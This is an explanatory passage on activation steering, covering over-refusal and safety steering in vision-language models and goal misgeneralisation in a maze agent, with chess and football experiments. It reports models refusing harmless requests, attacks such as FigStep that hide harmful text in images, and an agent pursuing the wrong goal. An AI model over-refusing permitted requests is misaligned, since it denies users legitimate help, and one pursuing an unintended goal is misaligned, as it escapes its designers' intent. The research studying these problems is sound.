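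The score is the share of requests that a model refuses, counting evasive replies as refusals. Human raters found rates from 0.7% to 76.3% among 20 models released by mid-2024. The web version of Claude 3 Opus had the highest rate, but the same model refused only 30.7% through the API, so the filters and instructions around a model can matter as much as its weights. Li and colleagues also rewrote the requests to be openly harmful. Models that refused more of the harmful versions tended to refuse more of the harmless originals.

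Accurate perception solves only part of the problem. On 30 requests that the models had refused, an accurate caption often helped when something only looked dangerous. For the other two types, the models mostly still refused after the researchers explained both the picture and the user's intention.

A model can keep its score on a general benchmark such as MMMU and still refuse many harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* reports that safety fine-tuning raised Qwen3-VL-8B's refusal rate on MOSSBench from 15.3% to between 24.7% and 27.0%, but the rate stayed at or below 5.3% on harmless requests similar to the training data. Zhang and colleagues found that blank images made some models refuse sensitive but harmless questions and had no such effect on neutral instructions.

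### A gate that reads one layer

A gate limits over-refusal by steering only when a request looks harmful. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced AutoSteer, which reads the activation at a single layer, in *Automating Steering for Safe Multimodal Large Language Models*. To choose the layer, they took pairs of safe and toxic sentences with similar wording and subtracted the safe activation from the toxic one. They then averaged the cosine similarity between these differences at each layer. A high average means that the change from safe to toxic has a consistent direction across pairs. In LLaVA-OV, the main test model, the average was highest at layer 20.

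This kind of criterion was a poor guide to where to steer in Qwen3-VL-4B's image encoder. It suits AutoSteer better because AutoSteer only reads at the chosen layer and intervenes elsewhere.

A network with one hidden layer of 64 units turns the activation into a probability that the request is toxic. Wu and colleagues trained it on 3,000 toxic and 3,000 safe examples and set the threshold at 0.5. Because its outputs cluster near 0 and 1, moderate changes to the threshold should make little difference, but its output can't show degrees of risk.

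When the gate opens, AutoSteer changes the output embeddings, the vectors that the model compares with its last activation to score each possible next token. It replaces each embedding e with

e' = (I + εW)e

where I is the identity matrix, ε = 0.1, and W is a matrix trained to produce a standard refusal. This is not activation steering in the strict sense, but it has the same effect as an activation edit. If c is the last activation, then

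c · (I + εW)e = (c + εWᵀc) · e

so the token scores are the same as if AutoSteer had added εWᵀc to c.

The next table compares the gated version with always-on steering for LLaVA-OV. The first four rows give the share of harmful requests that still produced harmful output, and the last two give accuracy.

| Test | Unsteered | Always on | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful text (VLSafe) | 60.0% | 2.0% | 4.2% |
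| Harmful text (ToViLaG+) | 44.8% | 0.0% | 3.6% |
| Harmful image | 70.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Harmful text and image | 30.0% | 1.2% | 9.6% |
| RealWorldQA | 61.8% | 60.8% | 61.8% |
| MMMU | 48.4% | 47.8% | 48.4% |

Steering every request had lowered accuracy by at most one point, and the gate recovered all of that loss. But it also let through more harmful requests, especially those that combined text and image. RealWorldQA and MMMU contain ordinary questions, so accuracy on them is weak evidence of how the model would handle requests like those in MOSSBench.

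How well a gate works also depends on what the model represents. In another model, Chameleon, no layer separated toxic images from safe ones well. Gated steering reduced harmful output on toxic images only from 52.0% to 43.7%, while always-on steering reduced it to 29.3%.

### Steering in proportion to risk

Park, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Misses Visual Risk*, found that AutoSteer's gate often missed new kinds of attack. Their own method, MoRAS, first has the model write a short caption of the image. It then puts the caption and a safety instruction before the request, and generates three tokens. The more these tokens' probabilities resemble those of a typical refusal, the higher the similarity score S. The risk is

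r = sigmoid(a(S − S_b))

where a sets the steepness and S_b is the average score on 100 calibration requests, so a request with an average score has a risk of 0.5. MoRAS then returns to the original request, without the caption or safety instruction, and steers the last layer for the first three tokens of the answer:

h' = h + r(μ − h)

Here μ is the average activation at the same position in replies to 50 harmful text requests. The activation is unchanged at r = 0 and becomes μ at r = 1 whatever the request, so at r = 1 the model in effect starts its answer with a refusal.

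The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. FigStep hides harmful text in images, and SPA-VL covers many categories of harm. The first three result columns give the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Method | SPA-VL | FigStep | MM-SafetyBench | MM-Vet score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2% | 59.3% | 40.1% | 30.5 |
| AutoSteer | 8.3% | 55.0% | 37.6% | 29.3 |
| Caption and safety instruction only | 7.1% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 28.6 |
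| MoRAS | 7.6% | 2.8% | 2.6% | 30.5 |

The caption and safety instruction account for nearly all the gain in safety. Steering lets the model answer harmless requests without the instruction in its prompt, which restores its general ability. This recovery was less complete on LLaVA-OneVision, where the MM-Vet score fell from 52.8 to 50.8 with MoRAS and 47.5 with AutoSteer. It fell to 37.1 with ASTRA, the defence built from altered pictures, which had lowered scores by about two points at most in its developers' own tests.

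Refusal isn't always the right response to a risky request. In *Learning to Steer*, Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2025) train a small network to predict a different steering vector for each input, so they can steer the model to refuse some requests and recommend consulting an expert for others. On MM-SafetyBench, this reduced LLaVA-1.5's average unsafe-content score from 0.276 to 0.082. A random vector of the same length also reduced it, to 0.183, which shows why steering experiments need such controls.

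### Letting the operator choose what to refuse

An operator may want a model to refuse harmless requests, such as off-topic questions to a tutoring service. A system prompt can state the rule, but models with little safety training often ignore it. When they do, comparing activations with and without the prompt gives a vector that represents the rule's wording rather than refusal.

Yang and colleagues' method, CR-VLM, avoids this by supplying the refusal. They run each forbidden question through the model twice, once as it is and once after appending the start of a refusal, such as "Sorry,". The steering vector s is the difference between the mean activations with and without the appended text, and the target activation for a forbidden question is h + λs.

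The method trains a small network on 200 allowed and 200 forbidden questions to turn each activation into a new one. It doesn't check requests against an explicit list of categories. Training moves the activations for forbidden questions towards their targets, while for allowed questions it keeps the activations where they are and pushes a gate value towards zero. Another loss term makes the average changes for the two groups perpendicular. A final term compares the change with one computed from images alone, so that the network doesn't rely only on the text.

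Without the perpendicularity term, LLaVA-1.5-7B refused between 80.5% and 100% of allowed questions, even though training already penalises any change to those questions' activations. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the network learning one shift and applying it to everything.

In the main test, the model had to answer questions on one subject and refuse others. Each cell shows LLaVA-1.5-7B's refusal rate on forbidden questions, then on allowed ones.

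| Allowed subject | System prompt | Fine-tuning | CR-VLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology (ScienceQA) | 0% / 0% | 54.0% / 0% | 95.0% / 0.5% |
| Physics (ScienceQA) | 0% / 0% | 9.0% / 0% | 99.5% / 0% |
| Geography (ScienceQA) | 0% / 0% | 64.0% / 0% | 93.0% / 0% |
| Mathematics (MMMU) | 18.0% / 35.0% | 23.5% / 2.0% | 97.0% / 9.5% |
| Art theory (MMMU) | 28.5% / 4.5% | 92.0% / 0% | 97.5% / 1.5% |
| Geography (MMMU) | 21.0% / 32.0% | 32.5% / 1.0% | 93.0% / 4.0% |

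With CR-VLM, each of the four models refused at least 79.5% of forbidden questions and at most 10.5% of allowed ones. Fine-tuning sometimes did better, especially for InstructBLIP, which refused over 90% of forbidden ScienceQA questions after fine-tuning.

School subjects are fairly easy to tell apart, however. Yang and colleagues motivate the method with rules that require finer distinctions, such as a ban on bitcoin trading advice where such trading is illegal. The refusal rates also don't show whether the answers to allowed questions were still correct. Because the small network learns the boundary from examples, an operator who changes the rule has to collect new examples and retrain it.

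### Refusing for lack of evidence

Some harmless questions can't be answered from the image. Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, tested three models on 900 such questions about 176 images. The questions needed outside context, contained a false premise, or were subjective or vague. Another model judged whether each reply attempted an answer or refused, and whether each refusal cited missing evidence, cited safety or gave no clear reason.

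To build a steering vector, they took the average activation on questions that a model refused without prompting and subtracted the average on those it answered. Both sets contained the same mix of question types so that the vector would not simply encode question type.

The next table shows how often each model refused with steering, with an instruction to refuse when the image lacks evidence, and after supervised fine-tuning on refusals.

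| Model | Unchanged | Steered | Instructed | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 13.9% | 21.9% | 40.9% | 87.7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.6% | 31.0% | 65.4% | 90.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.7% | 39.9% | 65.0% | 94.9% |

Instructions had a large effect, but it depended on their position in the prompt. Moving the evidence instruction from before the question to after it lowered refusal by about 8 points in the two InternVL models and raised it by 15 in Qwen2.5-VL. Fine-tuning had the largest effect, but the fine-tuned models both refused and attempted an answer in up to 31% of their replies.

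Steering had the smallest effect, but in each model the same vector raised refusal under all seven combinations of instruction and position, by 1.1 to 15.1 points. Suresh and colleagues compared it with a random vector of the same length and with one built after shuffling the labels "answered" and "refused" within each question type. Neither control clearly increased refusal, and the real vector raised it by 4.9 to 11.9 points more than they did. They tried only one control vector of each kind per model, under two of the seven conditions, but the result is good evidence that the vector's direction matters.

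Steering caused no refusals across 704 image-description requests per model, and MMMU accuracy changed by less than half a point. Those are easy cases, though. A harder test would ask about small but visible details, which an over-cautious model might say are missing.

### One kind of refusal or several?

Suresh and colleagues instructed models to refuse harmful requests and answer safe ones normally. On the unanswerable questions, which were all harmless, this hardly changed Qwen2.5-VL's refusal rate but raised InternVL3-2B's by 10 to 13 points, and most of the refusals cited missing evidence or gave no clear reason. If refusal were a single quantity, the instruction should have raised both rates. InternVL3-2B's increase could mean that refusing harmful requests and refusing unanswerable questions overlap in the smaller model. However, the instruction also included a request for a brief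 explanation, which may itself have led the model to detect what was missing.

Steering with the evidence vector mostly produced refusals that cited missing evidence, and at most 1.1% of replies changed from an answer to a safety refusal. This only weakly supports the idea that the two kinds of refusal have separate directions, because a model is unlikely to cite safety when it refuses a harmless question.

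Whether a model refuses a harmful request can depend on the kind of response requested. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, training Qwen3-VL-8B to refuse in text raised its refusal rate for harmful questions from 78.0% to 86.5%, but lowered it from 9.7% to 1.8% when the same requests asked the model to mark something in the image. Training on refusals to mark things raised both rates above 94%, but the model then refused 55.0% of harmless MOSSBench requests.

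The most likely explanation is that models refuse for several different reasons, but that these refusals share some of the same mechanism. CR-VLM and MoRAS both move the model towards the start of a refusal, whatever the reason for it. If this explanation is right, a gate trained to detect harm won't open for a harmless question that can't be answered from the image, so each reason needs its own gate.

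A direct test would compare the evidence vector with a safety direction such as the one D'Incà and colleagues extracted from text, then steer the model with the evidence vector on harmful requests and with the safety direction on unanswerable questions. Suresh and colleagues do not make this comparison in their main experiments.

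## What did the maze-solving network show about steering an agent's goals?

Adding a refusal vector to a vision-language model changes a single reply, but the same kind of edit to an agent that acts step by step can change where a long series of moves ends up. The best-known case is a small network that plays a maze game. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) built the game for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a study of agents that learn the wrong goal.

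Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue a goal other than the intended one. For example, an agent might solve an unfamiliar maze but go to the wrong square, whereas an agent that gets stuck has lost its skill. Langosco and colleagues argue that misgeneralising the goal can be more dangerous than losing the skill, because a capable agent can do more harm than an incompetent one.

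The agent is a mouse that starts in the bottom-left corner of a maze and earns a reward when it reaches a piece of cheese. In the main experiment, the cheese was always in the top-right corner during training. When the researchers later put it elsewhere, the mouse ignored it and went to the top-right corner. Going to the cheese and going to that corner had earned the same reward in training, so the reward did not favour the intended goal.

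Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the cheese placed randomly within larger top-right regions. The larger the region, the more often the agent found cheese elsewhere in the maze, but it kept relying on location until the region was quite large. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) rebuilt this maze environment to study how training could reduce the problem, and *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains similar agents to find objects of different shapes and colours.

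Mini and colleagues studied the agent trained with the cheese somewhere in a corner region of 5 × 5 squares. Going to the corner was not enough for this agent to succeed in training, because it still had to find the cheese there. It sees the whole maze at every step, as a 64 × 64 pixel image, and has no memory. Most of its layers are convolutional, meaning they compute each activation from a small neighbourhood in the previous layer. Activations on the left of a grid therefore mostly describe the left of the maze.

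Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, independently examined a network from the same work. In one maze without cheese, the network moved up with more than 80% probability. That could have been a habit of moving up, so they tried a maze in which moving left brought the mouse closer to its destination. The network moved left with 96% probability. These are single examples, but they suggest that the network had learned to go to a particular place.

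### When does the agent go for the cheese?

The 5 × 5 agent goes to the cheese in some mazes, heads for the top right in others, and occasionally stops somewhere else. Mini and colleagues tested whether features of the maze could predict the choice. The mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct route to any square. The routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner separate at a point the researchers call the decision square.

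They ran the agent in 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and no cheese in the training region. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A logistic regression (a simple model that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability) did better with three distances:

| Features used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (always guess "cheese") | 71.4% |
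| All three distances | 82.4% |
| Without the straight line from cheese to corner | 75.9% |
| Without the number of steps from decision square to cheese | 81.9% |
| Without the straight line from decision square to cheese | 81.7% |

The agent was less likely to go for the cheese as each of the three distances increased. The cheese's distance from the corner mattered most, even though every one of these mazes required the agent to choose between the cheese and the corner. Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent has several goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues. The regression supports this, since the distances would not have predicted a random choice between goals.

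They also conclude that cheese attracts the agent more when it is close in a straight line, whatever the walking distance. This would be odd for an agent that had learned only to collect reward quickly, because straight-line distance through walls doesn't affect how soon the mouse arrives. But the evidence for this is weaker, because leaving out the straight-line distance to the cheese lowers the regression's accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, and that distance correlates strongly with the number of steps (0.89). In the 13 networks for which they ran the same regression, straight-line distance had the expected negative effect in nine, no effect in three and a small positive effect in one. The other two distances had a negative effect in all 13.

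### Redirecting the agent with one activation

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid, for a total of 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues looked at the channels while moving the cheese and found 11 that tracked its position. In channel 55, for example, the activations are positive around the cheese and mostly negative elsewhere.

A channel can track the cheese without affecting what the agent does, just as the later layers of Qwen3-VL-4B's image encoder separated safe images from unsafe ones without controlling refusal. To test whether the 11 channels affected the agent's actions, the researchers ran the agent in one maze but replaced those channels' activations with ones from another maze. The most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, but in only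 11% when it was in the same place.

The 11% suggests that the channels also carry other information. A second test, over every open square in 30 mazes, supports the same conclusion. The figures are average changes in the action probabilities.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 that track cheese | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 others, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

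Moving the cheese changed the effect of replacing channels only for the channels that track the cheese. But replacing these channels changed behaviour more than replacing the others even when the cheese hadn't moved, so the researchers may simply have picked channels with a large influence on the agent.

They then steered the agent by hand, setting a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5 and leaving the other 32,767 unchanged. Real cheese produces a value of about 0.6. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and walked to the corresponding part of the maze, but this failed in some mazes and for some targets.

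To measure this, they removed the cheese and calculated how likely the agent was to take each correct step towards a target. The score for a path of t steps is the geometric mean of those probabilities:

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_t)^(1/t)

This makes short and long paths comparable. On mazes of 13 × 13 squares, the average score over all possible targets was 0.647 when the researchers edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. Even with a probability of 0.695 at every step, the mouse would complete a ten-step path without any other move only 2.6% of the time, compared with 1.3% at 0.647. It could still reach the target after a pause or a detour, but the score doesn't count those routes.

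The agent was less likely to reach targets far from the route between the start and the top-right corner, although the edit raised its chances at every distance. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways that the 11 channels don't capture.

### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

Editing one activation requires someone to find the right channel first. Mini and colleagues also used ordinary steering vectors, which don't. Write h(maze, cheese, mouse) for all 32,768 activations at the same layer, given the layout of the maze and the positions of the cheese and the mouse. The cheese vector is

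v_cheese = h(maze, cheese, start) − h(maze, no cheese, start)

This vector comes from one pair of pictures, whereas most steering vectors average over many. Radford and colleagues got unstable results from single faces, which differ from each other in many ways. One pair may be enough here because the two pictures differ only in the cheese.

When the mouse is on the starting square, subtracting v_cheese gives exactly the activations of a maze without cheese, so the intervention is guaranteed to work there. The real test comes after the mouse has moved, because the researchers keep subtracting the same vector even though it no longer equals the difference that the cheese makes to the activations.

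The second vector came from Alex Turner, who supervised the project and described it in a post in 2023. The team had noticed that the agent was more attracted to the top right when the maze had an open path all the way to the corner. Turner therefore edited a maze to add such a path and computed

v_top-right = h(maze with the path, cheese, start) − h(original maze, cheese, start)

The main text of Mini and colleagues' paper prints this difference in the opposite order. The version here follows their appendix and Turner's post.

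In maze 0, one of the team's standard examples, the cheese is on the left. From nearby squares, the unsteered mouse goes to the cheese. From most others, it heads right but settles in a dead end well below the top-right corner. With v_cheese subtracted, the mouse passes the cheese and behaves as it would if the cheese weren't there. With v_top-right added, it continues up to the corner instead of stopping at the dead end.

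The mouse tolerated a wide range of steering strengths. In maze 0, adding v_top-right at half strength had a minor effect, and adding it at full strength had a strong one. Five times the vector added little more, and at ten times the mouse still behaved reasonably. At 20 times, its choices broke down and it favoured moves down and to the left. Turner was surprised that such large edits did so little damage, because training had not prepared the network for them. Adding random numbers of about the same size as those in v_cheese did much more harm, making the mouse's moves partly incoherent.

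Both effects held across 100 mazes. At the decision square, subtracting v_cheese reduced the median probability of taking the route to the cheese from 0.81 to 0.03. Adding v_top-right clearly raised the probability of taking the route to the corner.

The reverse operations had almost no effect. Adding v_cheese did not make the mouse seek cheese more, and subtracting v_top-right did not make it avoid the corner. Neither Turner nor the paper explains why. By contrast, the smile vectors in h-space worked in both directions.

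Mini and colleagues also applied both vectors in the same run, subtracting v_cheese and adding v_top-right. The mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner, although they had expected the edits to interfere with each other. Their evidence is a set of example mazes, and they claim in the appendix only that the vectors "sometimes" avoid interference.

### Transfer to other mazes and networks

Mini and colleagues found that a cheese vector generally transfers to another maze only if the cheese there is within about two squares of its position in the original maze. For example, the vector from maze 0 also works in maze 795, which has different walls but has its cheese in the same position. The same vector fails in maze 3.

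The top-right vector transfers better between mazes, though sometimes with odd results. The vector taken from maze 0 sent the mouse to the corner in maze 2. In maze 28, its effect was closer to "go up, then right", and the mouse didn't quite reach the corner. A vector from the tiny maze 1 sent the mouse to the middle of the much larger maze 60.

Turner also tried the cheese vector on the other 14 networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained, each with cheese placed in a region of a different size. Before looking at the results, Turner gave an 80% chance that the vector would work on at least seven. It worked on 13, though the result for the 2 × 2 network was ambiguous because that agent rarely goes for cheese outside its training region. The remaining network was trained with cheese only in the corner square and never went out of its way for cheese, so the vector had no cheese-seeking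 to remove. The method therefore doesn't depend on a quirk of one training run. However, Turner judged success by looking at example mazes, and all the networks share one design.

### Does the vector change what the agent wants or what it perceives?

Turner called these edits "motivational vectors", as if they changed how much the mouse wants the cheese or the corner. They could instead change what the network detects in the maze. If the mouse no longer detected the cheese, it would walk past even if it wanted the cheese as much as before.

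For the cheese vector, the second explanation fits better, and Mini and colleagues largely accept it in their appendix. If the vector reduced the mouse's interest in cheese, it should work wherever the cheese is. The limit of about two squares makes more sense if the vector hides cheese at one place in the picture. In that case, applying the vector should also produce the same behaviour as deleting the cheese from the maze. It did in mazes 0 and 12, but in maze 7 the mouse behaved somewhat differently, so the explanation is incomplete.

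The way the researchers built the vector also favours this view. Unlike CASteer's vectors, which discard the concept's position, the cheese vector keeps a separate number for every position in every channel. Because the layers are convolutional, a pixel in the corner of the picture can affect only 25 of the 256 positions in a channel at this depth, so the vector is zero over much of the grid. Subtracting it can therefore do little to change how the network responds to cheese in a distant part of the maze.

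A reader of Turner's post proposed a similar explanation for the top-right vector. Suppose the agent values a square by how far right (x) and how far up (y) it is, with a bonus for cheese:

value = x + y + 10 (if the square has the cheese)

If the cheese is at (12, 14), where it is worth 36, and the best other square is a dead end at (24, 10), worth 34, the mouse goes for the cheese. If a vector then makes the network register an open path to the corner at (24, 24), worth 48, the mouse heads for the corner, although its values haven't changed. The reader called the formula very simplified, but it shows that a change in destination doesn't require a change in goals. The vector came from a pair of mazes that differed in whether they had an open path to the corner.

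The strange result in maze 60 fits this account too. The game surrounds small mazes with solid wall to fill a grid of 25 × 25 squares, so the top-right corner of a tiny maze lies near the middle of the picture. If the vector from maze 1 marks an open path there, it should attract the mouse to the middle of a large maze, as it did in maze 60. If the vector encoded a general desire to go to the top right, it should have sent the mouse to that corner instead.

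The same idea could explain why each vector works in only one direction. The table shows what information each edit would pass to the later layers if the vectors carry information about the maze.

| Edit | Information added | Already in the picture? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract v_cheese | No cheese at this place | No | Strong |
| Add v_cheese | Cheese at this place | Yes | Almost none |
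| Add v_top-right | Open path to the corner | No | Strong |
| Subtract v_top-right | Wall in front of the corner | Yes | Almost none |

An edit has a strong effect when it contradicts the picture and almost none when it repeats what the picture already shows. One exception is the network trained with a 6 × 6 region, where adding the cheese vector in maze 0 did make the mouse more attracted to the cheese. The open-path account also doesn't easily explain the result in maze 2, because a path copied from maze 0 may not connect with the corridors in maze 2, which has a different layout.

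Turner answered that the distinction is less sharp than it seems. In his view, saying a network wants something only means that part of its computation steers it towards that thing in some situations. That computation includes information about where the cheese is, so changing the information changes the motivation. Peli Grietzer, who had found channel 55, added that different cheese-tracking channels seem to trigger cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions, so they are more than a shared record of the cheese's location.

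This definition is consistent but leaves out a practical difference between changing an agent's beliefs and changing its values. Another reader pointed out that changing a belief gives reliable control only while the agent's plans are simple. A mouse that believes the cheese has moved will go to the new place. A more capable agent might respond to a false belief in many ways, and the person steering it would have to predict which. Changing how much it values an outcome should work in more situations.

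A vector that represented the value of cheese would change the mouse's choices wherever the cheese was, including places not used to make the vector. The cheese vector doesn't do this. The top-right vector can't be tested in the same way because the corner doesn't move, but the result in maze 60 is evidence against it representing the value of the corner.

### Turner's conjecture about language models

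Turner made a much broader prediction from these results, which he called the algebraic value-editing conjecture: simple vector arithmetic can deeply change many of the properties that matter for a model's safety, without retraining. For example, one would build a "niceness vector" from prompts that lead a language model to be nice and prompts that don't. Turner also hoped that subtracting a vector for deceptive reasoning might remove deception.

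Much of the appeal of steering vectors was that they could be combined. If a developer could use each vector at five settings (strongly or weakly added, strongly or weakly subtracted, or left out), ten vectors would give 5¹⁰, or almost 10 million, versions of a model. This assumes that the vectors don't interfere with each other and that each works both when added and when subtracted. Neither of the two maze vectors worked both ways.

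Turner initially estimated a 60% chance that the method could quickly change a tendency such as niceness in a language model, lowered the estimate to 35% after other vectors failed in the maze, and raised it to 65% after the top-right vector worked. By 2024, after several groups had steered language models with added vectors, Turner considered the conjecture true.

The modest claim that editing a network's activations can steer its behavior has held up well. Arditi and colleagues, for example, found a direction that controls refusal in each of 13 chat models. The claim that such edits change a model deeply is harder to support, since a fixed refusal vector often makes a model refuse harmless requests too. Turner phased out the term "value editing", agreeing with a reader that it was pretentious to speak of editing a model's values when nobody knows what those are.

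The question of whether steering changes what an agent wants or what it perceives also arises in language models. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) found a direction in Qwen3-8B that tracks how likely the model's current approach is to succeed. ("Value" here means expected success, as in reinforcement learning, not moral value.) Steering towards high value made the model correct itself less. The most natural reading is that the edit changed the model's estimate of how well it was doing rather than its goal.

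The maze results were always weak evidence for the broad conjecture. They show that adding a fixed vector can redirect a trained agent without destroying its ability to find its way, which was not obvious in 2023. But cheese is a visible object with a definite place in the picture, and a convolutional network stores it in a matching place in its activations, whereas honesty has no such location. The network also has no memory, so it can't carry a hidden plan from one step to a later one, and the maze therefore can't test whether subtracting a vector would remove deception.

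The method also relied on the researchers being able to delete the cheese or open a path while leaving the rest of the maze the same. Such an isolated change is rarely possible for a trait like a model's tendency to be nice. The usual substitute is to compare examples of good and bad behaviour. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) found in *Policy Gradient Steering* that vectors built this way failed even in a simple gridworld with two routes, because the activations at the fork are the same whichever route the agent takes.

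## Does the same method work in other reinforcement-learning agents?

Few behaviours have matched pairs like the ones Mini and colleagues used for the cheese vector. A researcher who wants an agent to take another route, or a football team to pass more often, can usually only compare activations from runs with and without that behaviour.

### Position and intention

With a language model, the researcher chooses both sets of examples, but an agent partly creates its own because each action changes what it observes next. If the agent goes north in one set of runs and south in the other, it soon sees different surroundings in each. The difference of means then reflects both where the agent is and where it is trying to go.

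Poupart and colleagues isolated this problem in a 3 × 3 grid with the middle square blocked. The agent starts in the middle of the left side and the goal is opposite, so the upper and lower routes both take four moves. The policy is a small network without memory, trained only to reach the goal. Without steering, it took the upper route 43% of the time.

They sorted successful runs by route and subtracted the average activation on the lower route from the average on the upper one to get a vector. At the starting square, where the agent chooses its route, the activations for the two routes are identical and cancel out, so the vector comes entirely from later squares. It represents being on the upper route, where the correct move is mostly to the right, rather than the upward move that leads there.

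Memory would not fully solve this. A network with memory can store information about earlier choices, but two runs with the same history still have the same activations until a random draw selects different actions.

K-Steer and COAST are more elaborate methods that use the same kind of data. K-Steer trains a classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart, then shifts each activation to change the classifier's output. COAST, a method for robots from *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026), multiplies activations by a matrix fitted to the two sets. The table shows how often the agent took the requested route.

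| Method | Upper route requested | Lower route requested |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 43% | 57% |
| Random vector | 45% | 57% |
| Difference of means | 41% | 52% |
| K-Steer | 45% | 56% |
| COAST | 49% | 51% |
| Policy gradient steering | 82% | 83% |
| Fine-tuning | 86% | 92% |

The three methods that compare activations did no better, or barely better, than a random vector.

### A direction from the policy gradient

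Policy gradient steering (PGS) compares actions instead of activations. Its vector is the average, over all steps in the example runs, of

ρ (G − b) ∇_h log π(a | o)

Here π(a | o) is the probability of the action a that the agent took after observation o. The gradient ∇_h log π(a | o) is the direction in activation space that raises this probability fastest. G is the reward that followed under the new objective, with later rewards counting for less. The baseline b is a typical reward, so actions that did better than usual count positively and the others negatively. The factor ρ corrects for runs that came from a different policy, and is 1 otherwise. Reinforcement learning uses the same formula to train a network, but takes the gradient with respect to the weights.

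Suppose the activation at the fork consists of two numbers, the scores for "up" and "down", and both actions have a probability of 0.5. The gradient is (0.5, −0.5) for "up" and (−0.5, 0.5) for "down". If the upper route earns +1 and the lower route −1, each run contributes (0.5, −0.5), so the average is also (0.5, −0.5). Adding this vector once raises the probability of "up" from 0.5 to 0.73. The difference of means at the same square is (0, 0).

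To choose the steering strength, PGS can set a limit ε on how far the action probabilities may move, measured by KL divergence:

α = √(2ε / (vᵀFv))

F is the average outer product of each gradient with itself, and vᵀFv measures how sensitive the action probabilities are to v. In the example, vᵀFv = 0.25, so limiting the KL divergence to 0.1 gives α = 0.89 and a probability of 0.71. The actual divergence is then 0.097, close to the limit.

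In the gridworld, one example run per route produced almost the same effect as 20 runs. PGS steered both hidden layers, while the comparison methods steered only the second. This doesn't explain its advantage, because PGS still reached 81% when it steered the second layer alone. Fine-tuning did slightly better when fitted on 20 runs, but it adjusted 484 numbers, while PGS stored 32.

However, part of the vector evidently encodes "up" rather than a preference for the upper route. Moving up is the right move at the fork, but in the upper right corner the agent has to move down to reach the goal. Steering towards the upper route there reduced the probability of moving down from 93% to 75% and raised the probability of moving up, into the edge of the grid, from 5% to 19%.

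### Chess and football

In a larger test, Poupart and colleagues used Maia-1500, a network that predicts the moves of human chess players at a given rating. They built one vector for each of three common tactics (forks, pins and skewers), using 40 puzzles per tactic. The reward was 1 for the correct move and 0 for any other.

On new puzzles, each vector multiplied the probability of the correct move for its own tactic by about 1.5 on average. With all three vectors active, the factor rose to 2.2. Fine-tuning gave almost the same results but changed 663,552 numbers, while the three vectors together contain 1,152.

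Poupart and colleagues present the larger combined effect as evidence that compatible vectors reinforce each other. But the combined steering is also stronger, which explains part of the effect. Each vector had a KL limit of 0.1, and the three together reached 0.69. Three unrelated vectors would give about 0.3 and three copies of one vector about 0.9, so these vectors overlap considerably. They may all steer the agent towards sharp tactical moves in general, which suits puzzles but not necessarily whole games. Poupart and colleagues acknowledge that puzzle scores don't measure playing strength.

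The researchers took a simulated football team that relies on pressing its opponents and tried to make it pass more. The table gives averages over five matches, with each method held to about the same KL limit. LoRA trains a small addition to the weights, and ReFT trains a small network that edits activations.

| Method | Passes attempted | Passes completed |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 12.8 | 6.0 |
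| Random vector | 17.8 | 5.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 10.0 | 4.8 |
| ReFT | 26.0 | 16.0 |
| LoRA | 56.4 | 32.0 |
| PGS | 64.0 | 29.8 |

PGS made the team attempt five times as many passes, and the completion rate stayed at 47%. The vector also increased passing against opponents it had not been fitted on. Full fine-tuning failed, but LoRA, which also changes the weights, did as well as PGS. The result therefore does not show that steering activations is better than changing weights.

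Results for other teams and objectives were much weaker. Poupart and colleagues tried to increase passes, regained possession and shots in four teams, using vectors built from each team's own matches. The target behaviour rose above the unsteered average in only five of the 12 cases, and one team's completed passes fell from 70.2 to 28.2. The results are noisy because each case had five matches, but reliable control would have increased the target behaviour in more cases.

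Part of the difficulty is probably working out which actions led to a reward. When the formula counted mostly the immediate reward, steering raised completed passes from 7.4 to 29.8 in one test. The effect almost disappeared when the formula gave nearly full weight to distant rewards, because many earlier actions then get credit for a late pass they had nothing to do with.

Steering with gradients also worked in Leela Chess Zero, a chess network trained by playing against itself. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) noticed that Leela's middle layers sometimes favoured the winning move in a puzzle, but its final layers replaced it with a safer one. They used a conventional chess program to score how each legal move changed the opponent's threats. Their steering vector was the average gradient of the expected change in these threats, which is mathematically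 a policy gradient with an immediate reward.

Steering Leela to give less weight to those threats raised the share of 10,000 puzzles it solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. At the best steering strength, it solved 519 puzzles it had failed before and failed 129 it had solved. Fifty random vectors gave much smaller gains on average. Steering also recovered the solution in 71.7% of a separate set of puzzles, where a middle layer had found it but the final layer had lost it. As with Maia, the benefit is specific to puzzles, where the winning move is often a sacrifice.

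### Editing a plan in Sokoban

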